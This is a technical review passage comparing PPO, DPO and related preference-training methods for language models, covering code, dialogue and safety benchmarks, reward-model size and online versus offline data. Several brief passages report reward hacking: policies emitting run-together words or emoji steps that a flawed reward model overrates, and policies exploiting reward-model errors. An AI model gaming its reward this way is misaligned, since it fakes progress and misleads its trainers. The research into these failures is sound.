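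Xu and colleagues next increased the batch size from 64 responses to 512, which raised pass rates on APPS by about 10%, and they recommend at least 512. Averaging over 512 responses instead of 64 cuts the random error in an update by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This matters most when success is rare. If 2% of programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 has a 27% chance of containing no passing program, while a batch of 512 has about a 1 in 30,000 chance.

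The last change was to update the reference model, which PPO normally keeps frozen. After each policy update, the reference model's weights became an exponential moving average, combining their old values with the policy's current ones and giving most of the weight to the old values. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but only weakly limits how far it ends up from the SFT model. This probably suits programming, where a correct program is good even if it differs greatly from the SFT model's usual output. It also means that PPO was no longer optimizing the objective from which DPO is derived, so some of its lead over DPO may come from the looser constraint.

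Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, so the gain from each one depends on what was already in place. The gains also depend on the task. The changes more than doubled PPO's pass rate on code but made little difference on Anthropic's dialogue data, where every version, from plain PPO to the one with all the changes, scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on a reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

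### Results at three model sizes

Xu and colleagues also ran the APPS comparison on smaller versions of Code Llama. These are the pass rates on introductory problems:

| Policy size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over iterative DPO | PPO's gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points | −0.6 points |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
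| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 10.2 points | 5.8 points |

PPO beats iterative DPO at every size, but its lead shrinks and then grows, so the table gives no basis for predicting the lead at 70 billion parameters. PPO is slightly behind SFT at 7 billion but ahead at the larger sizes, and that lead grows with size. One plausible reason is that PPO can reinforce only programs that the policy already writes, and a stronger model writes more that pass.

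The APPS test set has 1,000 introductory problems, so the standard error of the difference between two of these pass rates is about two points if the results are independent. The 0.6-point deficit at 7 billion parameters is well within one standard error, and the 2.7-point gain at 13 billion is only a little larger than one. The gain at 34 billion is about 2.6 standard errors. These results are fair evidence that PPO helped the largest model, but they provide very little evidence that it helped or harmed the smallest.

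Iterative DPO, by contrast, scored below SFT at all three sizes. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did not beat SFT either, and its lead over iterative DPO comes entirely from iterative DPO's drop below SFT. On these figures alone, a developer would have done best to skip preference training for the 7-billion-parameter model, which qualifies Xu and colleagues' statement that PPO surpassed other alignment methods "in all cases".

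Implementation mattered much more than model size here. Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters added 8.6 points to the SFT score, while the three additions to PPO raised its score by 26.4 points. Plain PPO at 34 billion did worse than iterative DPO at 7 billion. The two methods may also have received unequal attention, because Xu and colleagues looked for ways to improve PPO on code but used SafeRLHF for their main experiments on improving DPO. A comparable search on APPS might have found a better version of iterative DPO.

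Standard DPO training reduced the model's pass rate on CodeContests to zero. PPO set a new record on the test set under 10@1k, a measure that allows a system to write 1,000 programs for each problem and submit ten. The previous record belonged to AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from DeepMind that groups similar programs before choosing which to submit. The policies in the Tsinghua study had at most 34 billion parameters.

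### Test cases in place of a reward model

PPO's clearest wins came on tasks where it did not need a learned reward model, usually the weakest part of its pipeline. On Reddit summaries, small PPO policies sometimes learned to write strings of run-together words because the reward model scored them highly. A test suite is much harder to exploit in that way. Test results also determine the final ranking, so PPO trained on almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

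Test cases still pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests and estimated that extra tests and filtering had cut its rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass, from 62% to 4%. The paper also found many false positives in APPS. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined the 122 CodeContests test problems that come with Python solutions. For 35 of them, some supposedly correct solutions failed the tests, in some cases because the problem allowed several right answers and the tests accepted only one.

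How much would PPO lose if a reward model replaced the tests? Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, ran a close equivalent of that experiment with GRPO. They trained two Qwen3 models on the same 24,000 programming problems with different sources of reward. These are the average percentages of programs that passed on four benchmarks:

| Source of reward | 8-billion policy | 14-billion policy |
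|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Test cases | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler's own reward model | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Two of the reward models did worse than the tests and one did better. With the general model, scores were 7.7 points lower at 8 billion parameters and 4.0 points lower at 14 billion. These drops are comparable to PPO's leads over iterative DPO in the Tsinghua study, but the benchmarks differ too much to subtract one from the other. The reward model that did better also depended on test cases, because Zhu and colleagues used tests to sort its training pairs. They also gave zero reward to any program with invalid syntax, which may explain part of the model's advantage.

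Other experiments confirm that the best source of reward varies. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on compiler feedback clearly outperformed the raw feedback on in-house programming tests. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), running the code gave the largest gains for Qwen2.5-Coder, but static checking, which analyses a program without running it, did better for the other three models.

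A learned reward can also fail within PPO. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the Tsinghua group, used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Rewarding correct final answers worked. Adding a reward model that scored each reasoning step led the policy to produce many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and its accuracy fell.

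PPO can still work when the reward model is noisy. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that their reward model for code was more reliable at high and low scores than in the middle. They sampled several programs for each problem and trained PPO mostly on those with extreme scores. When they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring programs, the reward explained 95% of the variation in average correctness, up from 89%, and PPO's results on code improved.

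The APPS results are therefore good evidence that PPO can optimise an accurate reward better than iterative DPO did in the same study. They are much weaker evidence about PPO with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Replacing the tests with such a model would also hurt iterative DPO, because the model's errors would corrupt the labels on DPO's training pairs, and these experiments don't show which method would lose more performance. The dialogue tasks are more relevant to that question.

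### Safety and helpfulness on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues measured the share of safe responses on SafeRLHF and scored harmfulness and helpfulness separately. Standard DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. They then tried several ways to improve DPO.

Extra SFT on the preference data before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues had recommended, raised the safety rate to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues raised it further, to 95.8%, by removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe, then those in which both were safe. Unsafe pairs are worth removing because one of the two responses is still labelled "chosen", and DPO pushes the policy towards it. Removing safe pairs, however, discards good answers that could have taught the model to be helpful, and helpfulness fell.

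Iterative DPO did better still, reaching a safety rate of 99.9% over four rounds, but it remained less helpful than PPO. Safety alone can't rank the two methods, since a policy that refused every request would be perfectly safe. Their order on this task therefore depends on how much weight a developer gives to safety and to helpfulness.

All these scores came from models trained in the original SafeRLHF project. Those models probably reflect the tendencies of the dataset's annotators, and PPO's reward model was trained on such annotations too. This similarity may have raised PPO's scores, although it should also have raised those of iterative DPO, whose labels came from a reward model as well.

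Changing the DPO loss can improve both safety and helpfulness without new responses. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the loss is not equally sensitive to the two probabilities in a pair. If the chosen response has probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, a small change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss twice as much as an equal change in the chosen one's. They reweighted the two log-ratios to counter this. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, the safety rate rose from 68.2% to 86.2%, and the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78. Fixed data alone therefore does not explain standard DPO's weak result on this dataset.

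### Testing the three-response counterexample

Xu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the DPO loss permits bad policies that PPO rules out. In their example with three responses, the reference model never produces the third, yet DPO can end up favouring it, while PPO cannot. They generalise this into a theorem that the policies PPO can produce from a preference dataset are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

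The first half follows from the algebra behind DPO. If a reward function fits the pairs as well as possible, the log-ratios of its optimal policy fit them equally well. The second half requires the third response to have a reference probability of exactly zero, but language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives zero.

Once every response has some reference probability, the argument also runs in reverse. Take any policy that minimises the DPO loss and multiply its log-ratios by β. The result is a reward function, and its reward-model loss on the pairs is the same number as the policy's DPO loss. It therefore fits the pairs as well as any reward function can, and its optimal policy is the one we started with. With exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent any function, the two sets of solutions are the same. (Zero probabilities correspond to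 infinitely low rewards, so in those cases the equality holds only in the limit.)

In Xu and colleagues' example, the reward model gives the three responses rewards of 1, 0 and 10. The third response was not in the reward model's training data, and its reward is badly wrong. Only the infinite KL penalty stops PPO from exploiting the error. If the reference probabilities were changed to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with β = 1, multiplying each by the exponential of its reward would give weights of about 1.35, 0.50 and 220, and PPO's optimal policy would produce the third response 99% of the time.

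The KL penalty is still useful. To keep the third response below 10% in this example, its reference probability would have to be under about one in 100,000. Real responses are often far less probable. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The penalty can therefore keep any particular piece of gibberish improbable unless the reward model overrates it enormously. This protection is a matter of degree, though, rather than the guarantee the example implied.

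Ma and colleagues dispute the example. They argue that gradient training changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability, so a response that starts at zero stays there. DPO starts from the reference model and so would never reach the bad policy, even though that policy minimises its loss. They also tested a milder version with 20 prompts and 20 possible responses to each, where preferences fell off gradually around the best response. DPO's average reward was 4.28 when the training data covered every combination of prompt and response, and 4.71 when they withheld 40% of the combinations. Unseen responses did no visible harm, but this was a toy problem and they did not run PPO on it.

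The problem in the counterexample can arise even when no response has zero reference probability. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that every response has positive reference probability, that no response occurs in more than one pair, and that the policy can set each probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones keep any positive probability, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but does not prevent it. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that the loss supplies only one equation for the two unknown probabilities in each pair.

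A reward model trained on the same pairs lacks the same information, but PPO has a separate stage at which developers can address the shortage. Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model is easy to regularise, meaning that developers can limit how extreme its scores become, whereas DPO has few built-in limits. A reward model may also generalise sensibly to unseen responses because it started from a capable language model, but this advantage is less certain because DPO's policy starts from one too.

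Experiments on real language models show that DPO does move probability away from both responses in a pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that their combined probability gradually declined during training. The paper attributes this partly to the loss itself, whereas Xu and colleagues had pointed to offline data. Such a decline can be harmless if the probability goes to other good answers.

Preference training sometimes shifts probability to bad responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. They then used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

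Razin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the two responses. When the model represents the chosen and rejected responses in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the chosen one. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This may help explain why filtering worked so well on SafeRLHF, since two safe responses to the same prompt, such as two refusals, are often similar. It could also account for DPO's zero on CodeContests, where a correct program and an incorrect one may differ by a single line. However, Razin and colleagues tested only dialogue and short answers, not code.

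## Preference data and reward-model size: the Allen Institute study of 2024

In the Tsinghua study, PPO did best where test cases supplied the reward, but most requests to an assistant don't come with test cases. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, compared DPO with PPO that used a learned reward model, changing one part of the training at a time.

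Most of the experiments started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute built from Meta's Llama 2. The researchers tested each trained model on eleven benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so a benchmark counts for more if its category has fewer benchmarks. The only truthfulness benchmark makes up a sixth of the overall score, while each of the three instruction-following benchmarks makes up an eighteenth.

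### Fourteen preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues first trained with DPO on fourteen datasets, changing only the dataset each time. Two of the fourteen were versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models. The SFT model's overall score was 56.8, and the scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

The lowest score came from the 2024 data of Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote for the better of two models' answers. The score was low mainly because safety fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The model averaged 50.2 across the other five categories, slightly better than the SFT model's 49.8. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. Voters who dislike refusals could have had a similar effect, because part of the safety score measures whether a model refuses malicious requests. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the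 scores still ranged from 56.2 to 61.0.

Larger datasets did not reliably give higher scores. The 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer gave 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from Anthropic's 158,530 dialogue pairs. SHP-2's 500,000 pairs, with preferences inferred from votes on web forums, gave only 56.9. Within a single source, however, more pairs helped. Cutting the StackExchange data from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the score by 1.1 points, and cutting Nectar, a dataset of model-written responses, from 180,099 pairs to 60,908 lowered its score by 0.8.

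The method of turning GPT-4's scores into preferences also mattered. The version of UltraFeedback that picks the chosen and rejected responses by an overall score gave 60.3, and the version that uses the average of separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0.

The strength of the models that generated the responses made little difference. With 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from the strongest models, DPO scored 57.3, against 58.1 with pairs from middling models and 57.5 with pairs from the weakest. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the responses. But they did not vary the judge in this experiment, so it does not show how much the quality of the preferences matters.

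UltraFeedback leads mainly because it raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6. No dataset changed factuality by as much as a point. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks use a GPT model as the judge, so a policy trained on GPT-4's preferences has an advantage there that it might not have with human judges.

### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

For the main comparison, the researchers chose five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. DPO and PPO's reward model trained on the same pairs, and PPO then trained the policy on the prompts from those pairs. The reward model was the same size as the policy. The researchers had tuned both methods in pilot experiments on two of the datasets.

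The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's in each category:

| Preference data | DPO overall | PPO overall | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
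| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO outperforms DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The five datasets rank in the same order under both methods, and the gap between best and worst is 6.3 points under each. A developer could therefore have used DPO, which takes less compute, to choose the best of these datasets for a PPO run.

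Under DPO, the average gap between any two of the five datasets was 2.9 points, about four times PPO's average lead over DPO. This is a somewhat fairer comparison than the 9.5-point range across fourteen datasets, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of datasets tried. DPO with UltraFeedback also beat PPO with any of the other four datasets by more than two points.

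The lead of 0.7 combines some large differences that partly cancel out. Coding is the only category in which PPO won on all five datasets. On three of them, DPO made the model worse at coding than it had been after SFT, which PPO never did. Much of PPO's advantage therefore came from not making the model worse, as it did with the smallest model in the Tsinghua study. DPO was better on truthfulness with four of the five datasets. The trade-off was sharpest on Nectar, where PPO was 6.6 points ahead on coding and 8.0 points behind on truthfulness. A developer who cared most about truthfulness would have ranked DPO first on that dataset.

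PPO's safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered safety from the SFT model's 91.8 under both methods, but less under PPO. The safety gap between PPO and DPO on this dataset accounts for about 0.4 points of PPO's 0.7-point overall lead. Across the other five categories, DPO did better than PPO on Chatbot Arena.

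Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant. A paired t-test on the five differences in overall score supports this, with a p-value of about 0.04, but leaving out Chatbot Arena raises the p-value to about 0.1. The paper's appendix also lists a PPO run with nominally the same setup as the UltraFeedback result. It scored 61.7 rather than 62.2, a difference not much smaller than the average lead.

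PPO also took far longer to train. With UltraFeedback, it took about three days after ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. Sampling responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut PPO training from 60 hours to 12, but it lowered the score from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The Tsinghua study had found that larger batches helped PPO, but in this study each update still used only 64 responses. The larger batch therefore meant training on responses from older versions of the model, without making the updates less noisy.

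Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF roundup* that people in industry had privately described much larger leads for PPO, of "well more than 5% on average". He added that nobody specifies which benchmarks such claims refer to. PPO's lead in the study varies so much between categories that the choice of benchmarks could account for a good part of the difference between these claims and the study's results.

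### Larger reward models

In the next experiments, Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward model. They tried reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of about 260,000 preference pairs from six datasets. The policy always had 13 billion parameters.

The researchers first tested the reward models directly with RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and with best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. The last three columns in the table describe the policies that PPO then produced. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level maths problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the policy's responses to a baseline's.

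| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by five points but the overall score by only 0.6. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so five points is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are independent, and probably not due to chance. The overall gain is about the same as the half-point difference between the two identical runs. The researchers also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the 70-billion-parameter reward models, so the overall gain can't be attributed to reward-model size alone. The smaller reward model did worse at lower values of β, which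 fits the common finding that a policy can exploit a small reward model's errors more easily.

Reward models with better test scores often did not produce better policies. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture had the best RewardBench score but produced the worst policy of the four. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model came last on both direct tests, yet its policy came second. However, the reward model that scored highest in best-of-16 sampling also produced the best policy.

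When the larger mixture-trained reward model chose among 16 SFT-model answers to each GSM8K problem, accuracy was 67.5%, the highest of the four reward models. But a policy trained with PPO on the same model's scores reached only 51.5%. One possible reason for the gap is that the training prompts came from UltraFeedback and contained relatively little mathematics.

### Extra prompts and a second base model

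Ivison and colleagues also changed PPO's training prompts to target a particular skill. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, their best policy trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% for the SFT model and 58% with UltraFeedback prompts. But policies trained with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model did worse on GSM8K with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, perhaps because that reward model scored responses to unfamiliar prompts badly.

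The gain also disappeared when the researchers tried to improve the model overall. They added 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then drew a random sample as large as the original set. The overall score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. GSM8K scores rose with two of the reward models and fell with the other two.

Finally, they repeated the main comparisons with Llama 3 8B as the base model, after the same supervised fine-tuning and with the same settings:

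| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| PPO, reward model of the policy's size | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model and mixed prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

The first four rows are in the same order for both models. One sentence in the paper lists "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends that carried over to Llama 3, but this is a slip, because PPO scores 0.8 points higher with the small reward model and 1.7 points higher with the large one.

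The source of PPO's lead changed with Llama 3 and the 8-billion-parameter reward model. PPO scored 5.6 points higher than DPO in instruction following, while DPO was slightly ahead across the other five categories combined. DPO led by 1.8 points in truthfulness, where PPO had led by 2.2 on Tülu 2 with the same preference data.

The ranking reverses in the last row, where PPO with a large reward model and mixed prompts beat DPO by 1.4 points on Tülu 2 but lost to it by 5.2 points on Llama 3, and also did worse than SFT there. With mixed prompts instead of UltraFeedback prompts, the Llama 3 model's reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and its coding score from 55.0 to 48.2, although the extra prompts were about mathematics and code. Ivison and colleagues describe this result only as mixed prompts "not improving performance". The run may have failed, since its settings came from experiments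 on the older model. Lambert also reports in Interconnects that the team had less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to transfer a training recipe between models. The mixed prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points on Tülu 2, which looked harmless, but by 6.9 points on Llama 3. The models differ in pretraining as well as size, so the reversal cannot be attributed to scale.

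### Accurate reward models and good policies

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to the weak link between reward-model scores and policy performance. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark for reward models and then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A model trained with DPO on the same preference data as most of the reward models scored 60.3.

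| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately weakened | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different starting model or prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

A very bad reward model produced a bad policy, but above a benchmark score of about 50, further improvement made no visible difference. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues. Whether the reward model suited the policy mattered more. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama rather than a Tülu model, and PPO with it barely improved on SFT. The same reward model was the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, so the weak PPO result was not simply due to poor scoring of responses.

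Of the nine well-matched reward models, only two produced a PPO policy that beat DPO, by at most 0.4 points, and one produced a tie. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several PPO configurations, which should have favoured PPO. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have concluded that DPO was better by almost six points.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs them to be far enough apart. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a bad response. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the correct order, but the variance is only about 0.00007. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. It reverses the top two, but its variance is about 0.20,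 and it pushes the policy strongly away from the bad response.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound scales with the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may be nearly useless for training another. That could be why the mismatched reward models did so badly in the PPO runs on Tülu 3, though Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

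To check the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. They made an artificial reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. It was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Across the reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The artificial reward model accounts for much of that negative correlation, which should not be taken as a general rule. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when a policy has time to exploit an inaccurate reward model's errors.

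### Does a larger reward model help after all?

Later work found more benefit from larger reward models than the 2024 study did. Zhu and colleagues also trained smaller versions of their reward model for code. Their 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 35.4% with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, 37.2% with the 4-billion one and 38.6% with the full 8-billion one. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a model that learns when to use tools on questions about images. Its score on V*, a visual search benchmark, rose from 80.1 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to 85.9, 88.0 and 90.1 with reward models of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. More than half of that gain came from the increase from 7 to 14 billion.

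*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, contains the closest match to the Allen Institute experiment. It compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, and about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than the smallest. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%. The 7-billion reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, and training with it collapsed early unless the researchers added safeguards such as a KL penalty. Training with the 72-billion model was stable without them.

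These findings conflict less with the 2024 results than they seem to, because the later studies mostly report tasks close to what the reward model was judging, whereas Ivison and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, including some that preference training hardly affects. They also found a large gain on one task close to what the reward model was judging, AlpacaEval 2. Increasing the mixture-trained reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the score on that benchmark from 25.7 to 31.6, while the overall score rose by just 0.2. A larger reward model can therefore widen PPO's lead on one benchmark while barely changing it on a broad average.

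Later work supports the 2024 finding that reward-model accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy quality. AceCodeRM scored nine points lower than Skywork on an accuracy benchmark but produced a better policy in the code experiments of Zhu and colleagues. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better ArenaHard score.

The same problem affects DPO when a judge labels fresh responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train creative-writing policies. Language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judged which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing and others answered at once. Among the judges that answered at once, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The reasoning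 judges were more accurate at every size but produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. The final evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning, and it could have favoured policies trained by judges of the same kind. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

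## Fresh or fixed training data: whether larger models close the gap

The Allen Institute's comparison of PPO with standard DPO, like most, changed both the loss and the source of the responses. In *REBEL*'s summarisation experiments, iterative DPO closed at least half of PPO's lead by training on new summaries. The rest of the lead reflects the loss and any other differences, such as PPO's value network.

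The two parts may change differently with model size. If larger models learned as much from fixed pairs as from new responses, developers could train them with standard DPO and skip sampling. If the gap persisted, developers would need to sample new responses at any size, but would not necessarily need PPO.

### The same loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran one loss both ways. They chose IPO, the relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, because PPO has no obvious offline version. For each pair, IPO minimises

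(log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response − 1/(2β))²

With their usual β of 0.1, the target margin is 5. The online and offline runs differed only in where the responses and their labels came from.

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used four tasks: Reddit summarisation, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. People could not label every new response, so the team trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels to do it instead. The model reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. The team then used it to relabel all the pairs.

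The offline policy trained directly on these relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, which then labelled the policy's new responses. Online training therefore had no extra information about preferences, and its labels contained the smaller model's mistakes. An online win is thus more surprising here than in a video game, where new attempts earn true scores.

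Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, using the golden model to judge the results on 2,048 prompts. As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell under both methods, because each optimised an imperfect proxy for the golden model's preferences. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same divergence. Its advantage was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain this advantage, since the offline results pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration.

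### What explains the gap

Online training might outperform offline training only because the policy generates more varied responses as it changes. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. They shuffled the pairs because training on them in their original order, with the same starting model and loss, would reproduce the online run exactly. The offline policy trained on the same responses with the same labels, but its first batch could include responses from the end of the online run.

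Shuffling removed most of the online advantage on every task except Chatbot Arena, where performance stayed close to that of online training. Variety alone therefore does not explain the gap on the other tasks. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, which suggests that training pairs can come from a slightly older version of the policy as long as they resemble its current outputs.

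Better responses did not help much either. When both responses in each pair came from a policy that had completed online training, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, even though that model was weaker than the online policy. With fixed data, the responses' similarity to the starting model seems to matter more than their quality.

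Offline policies were also better than online policies at telling good responses from bad ones, but worse at writing them. Used as classifiers, the offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs, while the online policies did so in fewer than 50%. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate, so a falling DPO loss is weak evidence of a better policy.

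The researchers also replaced IPO with SFT on the better response in each pair. Online training still performed better on two of three tasks, but training on shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. So the order of the data matters more for some losses than for others.

### Policies from 770 million to 11 billion parameters

Tang and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem by training policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three of the tasks. They describe this as a 16-fold increase, although the rounded parameter counts give about 14. For each size and method, they divided the 90th percentile of the win rates across their runs by the online figure.

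On two of the three tasks, larger policies trained on shuffled online data came much closer to online performance. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also shrank, but much more slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the gap would level off. The pattern on Chatbot Arena was unclear.

The shuffled-data result suggests that larger policies depend less on seeing the pairs in the right order. This is of limited use to developers, because someone has to complete an online run to produce those pairs. A developer choosing between online training and an existing dataset still faces the gap between the two, which was present even in models with 11 billion parameters.

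The larger policies also trained on fewer pairs. The batch size was 32 for the smallest policy, 16 for the middle one and 8 for the largest, and the larger policies trained for fewer steps. An online policy that trains on fewer pairs may change less during the run, so its early and late responses would be more alike and shuffling them would do less damage, regardless of model size. SFT also varied, from three or four passes over the data for the smallest model to about half a pass for the largest.

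The preference model had 770 million parameters throughout. Tang and colleagues expect a larger one to widen the gap, because a more accurate preference model would let the online policy improve further before it starts to exploit the model's errors. Offline training would not benefit because it does not use the preference model. They did not test this prediction. Developers often enlarge the policy and the reward model together, and the two changes would then have opposite effects on the gap. The Allen Institute's results suggest that the benefit of a larger reward model can be small on a broad set of benchmarks.

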